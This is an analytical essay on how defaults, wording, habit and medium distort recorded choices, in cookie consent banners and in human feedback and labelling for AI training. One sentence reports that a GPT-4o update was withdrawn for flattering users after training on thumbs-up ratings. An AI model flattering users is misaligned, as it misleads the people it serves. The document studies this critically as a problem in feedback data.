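The yellow button that Machuletz and Böhme call a "default" combines a bright colour, a shortcut and a label that some students evidently misread, so it differs from a preselected answer such as a ticked box. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these features, so its results don't show how much a ticked box alone would affect memory or regret. They do show that a recorded yes can fail two tests of a genuine preference, because some students were wrong about what they had chosen and some did not endorse it once they knew.

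Machuletz and Böhme note that the European Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that people do not give consent by doing nothing or by leaving a preset option, such as a pre-ticked box, unchanged.

### What people think closing a banner does

Before that ruling, many websites treated silence as consent. Utz and colleagues looked at 1,000 notices from popular European websites in August 2018 and found that 27.8% offered no option. These sites took a visitor's continued use of the page as agreement.

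Visitors stay silent for many reasons. In a follow-up survey on the German site, 49 people explained why they had not clicked the notice. Twenty had not noticed it, nine thought their choice would have no effect, and six did not care which cookies the site used. Few of the answers resemble consent, though the proportions are unreliable because only a small fraction of visitors took the survey.

In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants what closing it did. Just over half (52.2%) believed that it rejected cookies, and 21.7% believed that it accepted them. The others were unsure or gave no answer. Most American sites treat closing the banner as permission, so most participants were either wrong or unsure.

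The researchers then counted each closed banner according to what the participant believed closing it meant, so someone who thought it meant refusing was counted as having refused. By this count, participants intended to accept cookies 63% of the time on the assigned sites and 62% of the time in ordinary browsing, and to reject them 30% of the time in both. The recorded refusals on the neutral banner had been 24% on the assigned sites and 14% in ordinary browsing. They were lower in ordinary browsing mostly because people had switched to refusing by closing the banner, which was quicker but did not work.

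That conclusion assumes that people who close a banner believing that this refuses consent do want to refuse. A participant with that belief might have no preference and close the banner only because it covers the page, but the correction would still count her as refusing. The close match between the two phases after the correction is some evidence for the assumption, since there is no obvious reason why a wrong correction would produce it.

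Farronato and colleagues also estimated which default would serve people best, using a model that puts a dollar value on people's choices and on the time banners take up. Among banners that appear site by site, the best design in their model shows every option plainly and treats closing the banner as acceptance. It would be worth about $0.60 per user per week more than the usual American design, which also treats closing as acceptance but hides the option to refuse. It also does slightly better than a design that treats closing as refusal, as European sites are supposed to do. Making sure people know what closing does would add about $0.20.

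The reasoning for counting a click on the X as acceptance is that most people accept when asked, so acceptance is the better guess about someone who doesn't answer. That guess doesn't show that any particular person consented. Nearly a third of choices were intended refusals, and under this default some people who meant to refuse would be tracked unless the banner told them that clicking the X meant accepting.

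### Who presses thumbs up or down

Chatbot users also stay silent most of the time. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. They randomly sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. Each response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only about 2% of conversations contained any rating.

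People may be more likely to press a button when an answer is very bad or very good. If the people who responded were typical, the low response rate would not matter much, because with enough users 0.6% still adds up to a lot of ratings.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an assistant receives 20 ratings, of which 7 are thumbs up and 13 are thumbs down. Taken at face value, people liked 35% of its answers. Now let k be the number of times more likely a dissatisfied user is to press a button than a satisfied one. Then:

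true odds of satisfaction = k × (thumbs up / thumbs down)

The true satisfaction rate is 35% if k is 1, 73% if k is 5, and 84% if k is 10. The same 20 clicks are consistent with all three rates. Collecting 20,000 clicks would not help determine k, because k also depends on the people who did not click.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) examined this problem at the technology company Cisco in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public dataset of many AI answers scored by GPT-4 and treated those scores as the truth. They simulated users who were more likely to rate some topics and kinds of experience than others. The plain average of the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings missed the true satisfaction rate by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the selection was.

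Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates the quality of each group, and weights the groups by how common they are among all conversations. This reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when the researchers also gave the model rough information about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to respond. Without that information, the more elaborate statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points.

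Morandi and Viswanathan write that a company can get the necessary information from its own feedback logs. This seems too optimistic. The logs record how many thumbs up and thumbs down users gave, but k also depends on how many satisfied and dissatisfied users stayed silent, which the logs don't show. Some of the correction's accuracy therefore probably comes from a good guess about k. A company could measure k instead by asking a random sample of users directly.

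They also report a real system that seemed 34% satisfactory based on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but turned out to be 83% satisfactory. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have had to be about nine and a half times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. That is plausible, but the figures come from an earlier publication describing the same method, so they are not independent evidence that it works.

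Who chooses to give feedback affects training as well as measurement. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the reward signals for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users. A model trained on such ratings learns from the people who rate responses, on the occasions when they feel like it.

### Conversations without a complaint

Because so few people use the buttons, developers also look for feedback in what users type next. "Thanks, that worked" suggests a good answer, and "this is still broken" suggests a bad one. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up prompt. About 7% of all turns were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The rest were opening prompts, which came before any answer.

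The satisfaction rate depends almost entirely on what the neutral turns mean. About 92% of the assistant's answers succeeded if a developer counts every follow-up without a complaint as a success, but about 12% did if the developer counts only the turns with a clear tone. Nam and colleagues make neither claim and recommend using the method to find conversations worth reading, which avoids interpreting the neutral turns.

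The neutral category probably covers several different things. Programmers may say nothing about a good answer because they have no reason to, but they often have to describe what is wrong with a bad one to get it fixed. This would explain why complaints outnumber praise by seven to one, and it suggests that many neutral turns follow acceptable answers. But about a third of conversations consisted of a single prompt, and the log doesn't show which of those users had what they needed and which had given up.

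The classifier makes mistakes too. It matched the judgement of two human readers on 75% of a test sample, and was better at recognising negative turns (85%) than positive ones (69%). Even a perfect classifier would measure only how the user felt, and a programmer may be pleased with code that contains a subtle bug.

How much feedback there is also depends on what counts as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used a broader definition than tone and had people label conversations from a public chatbot site. They found feedback in 43 of 74 second turns (58%), while Nam and colleagues found a clear tone in about 8% of turns. The two figures measure different things, and the 2025 study also reused conversations from an earlier feedback dataset, which may have contained more feedback than usual.

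### Starting points and suggested labels

Paid raters usually can't stay silent, because the task requires an answer, but the default position of a control can still influence them. Suppose a slider from 1 to 100 starts at 50. A rater who thinks the response deserves 50 and a rater who skips the question leave the same record, so the designer has preselected an answer and given silence a meaning. Raters who do move the slider may also stop too close to where it began. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number anchoring.

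No published experiment seems to have tested how a slider's starting point affects the scores people give AI outputs. Designers can still easily remedy the problem by hiding the handle until the rater clicks on the scale and storing a skipped question as missing rather than as 50.

Pre-filled labels are a more pressing case because they save money. A developer may ask a language model to label each item, for example as hostile or not hostile, and then ask a person to check the label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this on subjective tasks by showing crowdworkers a model's suggestions. The workers often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels, but they did not work any faster. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, the models appeared to perform better.

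The last result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose people working alone would agree with a model on 70 of 100 items. If they see its labels first and accept half of the 30 they would have disputed, they will agree on 85. The model's measured accuracy rises by 15 points even though the model has not changed.

A pre-ticked box on a cookie banner reflects what the website wants, but a label suggested to a worker may contain useful information. A worker who changes her mind after seeing it might have noticed something she had missed. On a factual task, the developer can check her answer against the correct one. A subjective task has no independent answer key, so the developer can't tell whether workers were persuaded by the suggestion or accepted it out of laziness unless some people also label the same items without seeing it.

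### Consent to training on chats

AI companies also ask users for permission to train on their conversations, a request much like cookie consent. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would begin training its Claude models on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans, if users allowed it. Existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent button to accept the new terms. A smaller switch below it, already on, allowed training. Users could postpone the decision until a deadline in the autumn, but then had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

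OpenAI's equivalent is a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which was on for individual accounts unless the user found it and turned it off. Both companies excluded their business products from training by default.

Anthropic's pop-up used a preselected answer. Every user eventually had to respond, but one who pressed "Accept" without looking at the switch had agreed to training. With OpenAI's setting, silence counts as agreement, since a person who never opens the menu contributes data without answering any question.

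Neither company appears to have published the share of users who opted out, so outsiders can't tell how much these defaults matter. The cookie results suggest that the effect could be large, but the numbers don't apply directly to chatbots. People might read a chatbot's notice more carefully than a cookie banner because they have a continuing relationship with the chatbot, often tell it private things, and, in Anthropic's case, saw the notice once rather than on every website they visited.

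The default can also determine what kind of people the data describe. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 100 would always turn training on, 100 would always turn it off, and 800 would leave the switch as they found it. Then 900 people contribute if the switch starts on, and 100 if it starts off. Suppose half of the 100 who would always turn training on are programmers, compared with a tenth of the 800. Programmers would then make up about 14% of the contributors if the switch starts on and 50% if it starts off.

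A developer who leaves the switch on by default gets a broader sample, but most of the people in it never made a decision. Leaving it off gives clear permission, but from an unusual group. Asking everyone to choose between two equally prominent buttons, with neither preselected, would avoid both defaults, although some people would still press whichever button was nearest.

OpenAI has told users that it may train on a whole conversation if they rate a response in it, even if they have opted out of training in their settings. A thumbs-down can therefore act as consent to training, and a user who presses it to complain about one answer may not know this.

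## Wording, number of options, rating scales and medium

A designer also decides how many options to list, which words to use, whether to ask for a score or a choice, and whether people read the material or hear it. These decisions can change the answers even when every option is equally easy to pick.

### A longer list next to the same button

On the German shopping site that Utz and colleagues studied, visitors accepted the plain yes-or-no notice far more often than the notices with unticked boxes, on which only 1–4% allowed anything. Accepting also took more clicks on the longer notices, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options.

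Nouwens and colleagues came closer to isolating it. In one of their experiments, every notice had an "accept all" button on the first page, so accepting always took one click. Some versions also listed on that page the purposes of the tracking, the companies that would receive the data, or both. Each of the 40 participants answered each version four times.

Adding a list of purposes to the consent notice lowered acceptance by 8.8 percentage points, and adding a list of companies lowered it by 20.0. Showing both lists lowered it by only 11.9 points. The sample was small and the margins of error overlap, so chance may explain why both lists together had less effect than the list of companies alone.

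Perhaps people refused because seeing which companies wanted their data gave them a more accurate idea of what they would be accepting. If so, their refusals may reflect their preferences better than a yes to a shorter notice would. But the researchers had picked the company names from real websites to include unfamiliar foreign firms and strings of gibberish, which may have alarmed people more than a typical list would. The notices also had switches, all initially off, and some participants submitted these unchanged instead of pressing "accept all".

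Across both of the team's experiments, people used the switches to accept only some purposes or companies in just 17 of 1,280 answers (1.3%). Selective answers were also rare in the study by Farronato and colleagues, but of the few people who gave them, 83% allowed cookies for functionality and 7% allowed them for advertising. An "accept all" button cannot record that difference. People who take the trouble to customise their settings are unusual, though, so these figures don't show what everybody else would have chosen.

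A paired choice between two AI answers similarly combines several judgments in one click. The rater who preferred the short, cold-water answer about the wool jumper may have cared about accuracy, length or tone, and the click doesn't show which.

### "Cookies", "your data" and plainer words

Researchers have tested the wording of consent notices much less than their layout. The experiment by Utz and colleagues found little difference between "uses cookies" and "collects your data", although slightly more people responded when the notice mentioned cookies.

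However, that experiment could hardly have found a large effect on consent, because it used the notice with unticked categories, on which at most 0.1% of visitors accepted everything and 0.3–1.4% accepted something. With so few people accepting, neither wording could lower acceptance by much. A test on the two-button notice, which many more people accepted, would have been more informative.

People also disagreed about what the buttons meant. Utz and colleagues asked visitors what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of the 94 who replied, 28 expected to lose access to the site, 17 expected parts of it to stop working, and 12 thought it would carry on as if they had accepted. Only four mentioned that they would still be able to use the site. The proportions are rough because few visitors took the survey. Still, consent doesn't express a genuine preference when it rests on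 a mistake about what "Decline" does.

Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, tried to make banner texts easier to read. They extracted the text of 181 English-language banners, used an AI model to match each one to a standard list of eleven purposes, and replaced the text with plain-language descriptions of those purposes. On the FOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, one banner went from 17.33 (a college graduate) to 8.1 (roughly a seventh grader). The original text scored as easier to read in only 4 of the 181 cases.

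No visitors saw the rewritten banners, so the study did not measure consent rates. Readability formulas use features such as sentence length and uncommon words, which are an imperfect guide to whether people understand a text. One existing banner got a perfect comprehensibility score although it mentioned little more than that the site used cookies and that continuing to browse meant agreeing.

The rewriting also replaced vague phrases with specific descriptions of what a site does with data. An experiment on real visitors would therefore have to separate the effect of plainer words from the effect of more information. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, more information on the first page lowered consent, so a plain-language banner might also lower consent, even if every visitor found it easier to read.

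### Five screens for the same tweets

Survey researchers have studied wording and question order for decades. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether something similar happens when people label training data, and whether the effect carries over to the trained model.

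In late 2022, researchers recruited 917 Americans through Prolific to judge 3,000 tweets. Everybody read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and could apply one label, both or neither. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five versions of the task, and three people judged each tweet in each version. The table shows how often participants applied each label.

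| Version of the task | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

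People applied the hate speech and offensive language labels least often when both were on one screen. The version that produced the most hate speech labels produced a quarter more than the single screen. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the largest difference between versions is about 0.3 for each label. That is larger than the effect of any change in order or colour on Farronato and colleagues' banners, but much smaller than the effect of hiding an option.

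The single screen needed fewer clicks, so some people may have ticked one label and moved on. Clicks can't explain the difference between the last two rows, because both versions used the same screens and the same number of clicks. In both, people went through all their tweets twice, and only the order of the two passes changed. They applied each label more often when it came in the first pass. Kern and colleagues suspect that people were tired by the second. The order effect was larger in an earlier experiment they cite, where people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

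The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that was a common choice for sorting text, and repeated the training ten times per version. All the models labeled the same 750 tweets, none of which were in the training data.

The models' predictions differed. Kern and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 between models from the four multi-screen versions, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between the single-screen model and each of the others. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.75 and 0.84 for every pair of models.

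Some of this disagreement would have appeared even with identical screens, because each version used different people and collected only three judgements per tweet. That explanation is less convincing for offensive language, where the version with the most unusual labels also produced the most unusual model. But the models didn't do best on test labels from their own version, as they should have if each version's labels reflected a distinct idea of what is offensive. The screens may have mostly changed how readily people applied a label, rather than what they took it to mean.

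Labelling tweets is a different task from choosing between two AI answers, and BERT is far smaller than a modern reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Kern and colleagues also left open whether language models would be sensitive to the design of a labelling task. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) finds that AI annotators are reliable but also sensitive to task design. An annotator, human or AI, can consistently give an item one label in one version of a task and a different label in another. A developer who checks for consistency within a single version will miss this.

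### Scoring an answer and choosing between two

A person can prefer one option when choosing between two and the other when scoring them. Psychologists call this a preference reversal and documented it in the 1970s with gambles. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. One explanation is that people focus most on whatever matches the form of the answer, so they think about the size of the prize when they name a price and more about the chance of winning when they choose. If so, they partly form the preference while they answer, and researchers call the result a constructed preference.

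Something similar could happen with the two answers about the wool jumper. A rater who sees each answer on its own might give the hot-water answer 6 out of 7, because it is friendly and thorough, and the cold-water answer 5. If she sees them together, she might notice that they contradict each other about the temperature, think about it, and pick cold water. Her scores would train a reward model to rate the hot-water answer higher, while her choice would train it to do the opposite.

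Pairwise comparisons and single scores both have known weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which is about AI judges, points out that single scores make subtle differences hard to see and depend on how each rater uses the scale. If a strict rater gives the better answer 5 and a lenient rater gives the worse one 6, the worse answer ends up with the higher score.

A direct choice by one rater avoids that problem, but the rater may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle, because it would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. If the three choices occur equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as though the rater had no preferences.

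In a test reported in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored AI answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or two together, and the researchers used the scores to determine which answer in each pair was preferred. The two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they see two answers together.

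The annotators gave scores in both cases, so this directly tests the difference between seeing one answer and seeing two, and only indirectly the difference between scoring and choosing. The 58% disagreement is also less dramatic than it looks. If every comparison had a winner, random judgements would disagree only half the time, so ties probably account for much of the figure. Two answers can both get a 6 when annotators see them separately, but differ by a point when they see them together. Annotators would also have disagreed with themselves sometimes if they had repeated the same method, and only the disagreement beyond that is due to the change of method. Even so, a developer who mixes single scores with side-by-side judgements has little reason to assume that they measure the same thing.

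### The same answers, read and heard

The experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, which found a small advantage for the second answer, mainly tested the effect of the medium. The researchers randomly assigned 48 of the 94 raters to read the answers and the other 46 to hear the same words, so each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

When the researchers averaged the scores, readers and listeners favoured the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as expected by chance. The medium may not have caused all of this disagreement, because raters using the same medium didn't agree reliably either. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers split the raters within each medium into random halves. The two halves picked the same winner only 54% of the time for text and 56% for audio.

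Each half had only four or five raters per answer, so two full groups of nine would probably have agreed somewhat more often. But many of the pairs must have been close, and the winner of a close pair can change whenever the raters change. So the 53% figure alone is not evidence that the medium matters.

Better evidence comes from modelling the difference between the two scores that each rater gave to a pair. Hearing the answers shifted these differences by different amounts on different prompts, typically by around 13 points on the 100-point scale, but not in any one direction overall. Variation of that size between prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

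Listeners also declared preferences based on smaller score differences. When readers declared a preference, their two scores were 41.7 points apart on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. The median gaps were 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. If a developer converted scores into wins and counted any gap below 25 points as a tie, they would keep most of the preferences that readers declared and discard most of those that listeners declared.

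Raters in both media gave longer answers higher scores, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers (4.9 points) than for listeners (3.5 points). The evidence for this difference is weak, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 3.02 points. The difference is still plausible, because readers can see at a glance that an answer is long and can skim it, while listeners in this experiment had to play the whole answer.

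The pairs on which readers and listeners disagreed most suggest how the medium can affect ratings. One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish. Readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one (82 points to 48), while listeners preferred the single fact (91 to 58). One listener complained that the longer answer had gone off course. In another pair, one answer ended with a stretch of irrelevant, invented dialogue. Readers rated it about the same as the other answer (68 to 66), presumably because they could skip the extra text, but listeners rated it much lower (34 to 75). These are extreme cases out of a hundred, so they don't show how much the medium usually matters.

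The winner also differed more often between readers and listeners when a prompt depended on context. It differed 68% of the time on the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn in the conversation, and 35% of the time on prompts that stood alone.

Part of the effect may come from the computer voice rather than from listening itself. In a smaller follow-up with a more expressive voice, the gap listeners needed before naming a winner moved about 61% of the way towards the gap readers needed. That voice also spoke faster and came from different software, so expressiveness may not explain the change.

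These results matter for spoken assistants because developers often build speech datasets by running existing text through a speech generator. If they also keep the preferences that came with the text, they will train the assistant on the judgements of people who read the responses and could skim them.

### Answers meant to teach the AI

People may also change an answer because they know what it will be used for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2, but it may teach the proposer to be fairer next time.

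Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their decisions would train an AI. There were five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from the researchers' university, WashU. People who knew they were training an AI changed their decisions to teach it the behaviour they wanted. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman and colleagues, reports earlier experiments with the same game in which people gave up money to make an AI fairer.

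Their motives are harder to establish. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) consider whether people respond intuitively to a social norm or calculate what will benefit them. The difference matters to a developer because a rater who follows a norm gives information about how she thinks an AI should behave, while one who expects to deal with the AI later and wants better offers from it is bargaining.

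Telling people that their answers will train an AI changes what the answers do, not just how the question is framed. Someone can consistently accept $2 for herself but reject it as a lesson for an AI, because she has one preference about her own money and another about how machines should treat people. A developer goes wrong only by treating the two answers as measurements of the same thing.

That mistake is easy to make with preference data. Paid raters usually know they are helping to train a system, while a programmer who accepts a code suggestion is probably thinking about the code. But the ultimatum game puts fairness and money directly at stake, so the effect could be much smaller when someone compares two answers about laundry.

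### Preference data as a survey

Survey researchers have long had to deal with wording, scales, question order and respondents who guess what a study is for. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a form of survey research, because developers elicit people's judgements, filter them and combine them into a single result. Kreuter also worked on the experiment with five labelling screens.

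They conclude that current practice falls short of established survey standards in four main areas. The first is construct validity, meaning whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. A rater who clicks on the more "helpful" answer may be judging how confident it sounds. The second is defining the population whose views the raters stand for, since it is unclear whom a few dozen contractors who passed a screening test represent. The third is how developers aggregate answers, since they often filter out or collapse disagreement, and the fourth is how they interpret the outcome.

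D'Alonzo and colleagues also compare RLHF to content moderation, because it determines which outputs a system will produce and which it will suppress. Developers tell raters what counts as good behaviour before they judge anything. In an opinion survey that would be a serious error, like telling voters which policies are sensible before asking for their views, but it is normal in content moderation because the company has a policy and wants everyone to apply it in the same way.

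A developer could therefore reply that its raters were never supposed to express their own preferences, so survey standards for measuring opinion don't apply. This is a reasonable defence of detailed instructions, but it means the developer can no longer present the trained model as a reflection of what people prefer, because the model reflects the developer's own policy as raters understood it. Some survey standards would still apply. Kern and colleagues gave everyone the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, but the design of the screens still changed how often people applied them.

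*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* relies on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. That method can establish what one company has disclosed, but OpenAI may test its rating tasks more carefully than it discloses. D'Alonzo and colleagues want much more transparency about RLHF, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. Developers should also disclose the layout of the task. Even if a developer published its full instructions and every rater's background, outsiders would still not know whether the raters saw one answer at a time or two.

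## Habit, fatigue and answers without an opinion behind them

Answers can be distorted even when a screen has two equal buttons, nothing hidden and nothing preselected. People bring habits from earlier screens, and they often have no opinion about the question. They click something anyway, and the click is recorded the same way as a considered choice.

### Trained to accept

People who repeatedly see the same kind of computer dialog tend to start ignoring it. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, call this habituation and note that earlier research had demonstrated it for security dialogs. If a dialog blocks the page, people can't ignore it, so they get into the habit of quickly clicking the usual button.

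Böhme and Köpsell looked for this habit in *Trained to accept?* (2010), years before the GDPR. They showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests made users less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to agree. Button labels indicating that the decision was voluntary also made consent less likely.

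Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people had become used to dialogs that offer no real choice, presumably from software licence agreements, and blindly accepted anything that looked similar. A polite dialog looks less familiar, so fewer people accept it automatically. The researchers think politeness did win some people over, but habit had a larger effect.

Click logs can't confirm this explanation, because people who read a label presenting the decision as voluntary also learn that they may refuse, and some may have refused for that reason. In either case, some of the people who accepted the ordinary version probably didn't realise or consider that they had a choice.

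### Agreeing to everything

In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people in the United Kingdom for their first impressions of eight news websites. This was a cover story for studying how people answered the consent notice that opened each site. The eight notices covered every combination of three dark patterns, from none to all three: preselecting "Agree", making it blue, and putting the option to refuse behind "Manage options" instead of on the first page.

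Participants agreed in 93.8% of their decisions, and only 4.0% of participants ever varied their answer. Most agreed even to the notice with no dark pattern. In 40% of cases, they reported not reading the text.

None of the three dark patterns had a clear effect, but this is weak evidence that they don't work. Almost everybody agreed anyway, so hardly anyone was left to sway. Only about nine people varied their answers, which makes the estimates very imprecise. Hiding the option to refuse could have done anything from halving the odds of agreeing to multiplying them by 18.

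Graßl and colleagues suspected that years of consent notices had conditioned people to agree. They repeated the experiment with 255 people and all three designs reversed to favour refusal. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36.1% of participants varied their answers. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusing, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. Colour again had no detectable effect.

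These effects seem too small to explain the whole drop. If people had still agreed 93.8% of the time on the plain notice, applying the two estimated effects to the notices that used them would bring average agreement down to about 85%, not 53%. So people in the second experiment probably refused more often on the plain notice too.

One possible reason is that the two experiments used different people, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them to one experiment or the other. Another is that seeing one notice affected how people responded to the next. Someone who has just seen a notice that made refusing easy may look for the option to refuse on the next one.

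### One plain banner after six different starts

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested this carry-over directly in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*. They ran the experiment for the CNIL, the French data protection authority, with 3,947 people in France. Participants looked up product details on three fictitious shopping sites that they believed were real. Each person saw one of six randomly assigned banners on the first two sites. On the third, everyone saw the same plain banner with identical "accept" and "decline" buttons.

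The table shows the share of people who refused cookies or customised their settings instead of accepting everything.

| Banner on the first two sites | First site | Third site (plain banner for all) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17% | 19% |
| No "decline" on the first page | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | About the same as on the first site |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Buttons that mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |
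| Traffic-light colours and warning icons | 38% | 27% |

Refusal rates on identical plain banners ranged from 10% to 36%, depending on what people had seen a few minutes earlier. The four designs that changed answers on the first site kept between 38% and 69% of their effect on the third.

Bielova and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because they measured the carry-over so soon. Habit also may not have caused all of it. The buttons that mentioned tracking read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked". Someone who learned from them what accepting means would have good reason to apply that knowledge on the next site. Carry-over from the banner without a "decline" button is harder to explain as learning about cookies. People may have learned that looking for a way to refuse was not worth the effort.

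Hiding the refusal option cut refusals and customised answers by about three-quarters on the first site, close to the 74% drop in rejections on Farronato's assigned sites. Highlighting "accept" with colour had no effect, as in most earlier experiments, but highlighting "decline" surprisingly doubled the refusal rate. Graßl and colleagues had found no such effect with a much smaller sample.

Habit could explain this difference. If people automatically click whichever button stands out, and that button is usually "accept", highlighting "accept" will not change much, but highlighting "decline" will redirect the click. The response times fit this explanation. People spent 4.2 seconds on the banner with "decline" highlighted and 4.1 seconds on the plain banner, but 5.7 seconds on the banners with tracking labels or traffic lights. Those last two designs may have made people think, while the highlighted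 "decline" button may just have replaced unconsidered acceptances with unconsidered refusals.

Among people who accepted cookies, half said they did so out of habit. In a survey after the third site, 31% of all participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, yet only 17% had refused or customised on the first plain banner. Bielova and colleagues treat the survey answers as closer to people's true preferences. That is debatable, because the survey also presents options on a screen, and its general question about data sharing prompts people to think about privacy when they aren't waiting for a web page.

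People's opinions of their own choices are more direct evidence. When the researchers reminded participants what they had chosen, 78% of those who had refused were satisfied, compared with 48% of those who had accepted. Many of the rest were indifferent rather than unhappy. By the endorsement test, a refusal was better evidence of a preference than an acceptance. But people who refuse may have stronger views, so this doesn't mean that those who accepted would have been happier refusing.

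### More banners, same choices

If people accept because they are tired of banners, showing them more banners should increase acceptance. Farronato and colleagues tested this with their extension, which showed banners more often to half of the participants, and found no significant effect on choices.

This is compatible with the carry-over that Bielova and colleagues measured. The French participants saw one design twice before the plain banner, so they could learn what to expect. Farronato's participants saw six designs in random order, so no single habit worked for all of them. They also already had years of experience with banners, and another week may add little to a habit that is already strong. Repeated banners still take up people's time even if their answers stay the same.

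Paid raters answer far more questions in a row than website visitors do, so fatigue might matter more in preference data. The evidence so far is mixed. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters sped up as they worked through their pairs of answers, but that their ratings did not drift. Kern and colleagues found that people applied fewer labels on their second pass through the tweets, and suspected that tiredness was the reason.

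Broukhim's raters judged at most 20 pairs, so the result may not apply to people who rate all day. Average ratings can also stay stable while raters become less careful. If a tired rater's scores become more random but are as often too high as too low, the average will not change.

### Four kinds of answer

Political scientists noticed long ago that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who compared the same people's answers to political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation was so low that many people seemed to have no stable attitude. Later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

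Such an answer is a non-attitude. Someone with a constructed preference does form a view while answering, but may form a different one the next day. Ghafouri and colleagues use both ideas to sort raters' answers into four kinds:

- A non-attitude contains no information about what the rater values. They recommend that developers exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference contains some information, but it depends on what was salient at the time. The remedy is a better way of asking.
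- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater who misunderstood the scale or didn't read the answer. The developer should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, although it may still be weak or unsettled. This is the kind to train on.

They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and they don't claim that most preference data are worthless. They expect more trouble with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

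### Similar items, different scores

A single rating doesn't show which kind it is. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. Most preference datasets contain few such cases, but the researchers found two datasets they could use. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

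The search used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. The researchers compared the lists using cosine similarity, where 1 is the closest match. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, but lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms because nobody there rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

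The 15-point threshold was chosen because it was about one standard deviation of the score differences in both datasets. A fair number of differences will always exceed a threshold set this way, so the number of inconsistent pairs is less informative than the size of the largest gaps.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The figures can differ because raters with more pairs have more influence on the overall rate, while the median counts each rater once. For example, if one rater has 5 inconsistent pairs out of 80 and four others each have 3 out of 5, then 17 of the 100 pairs are inconsistent, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

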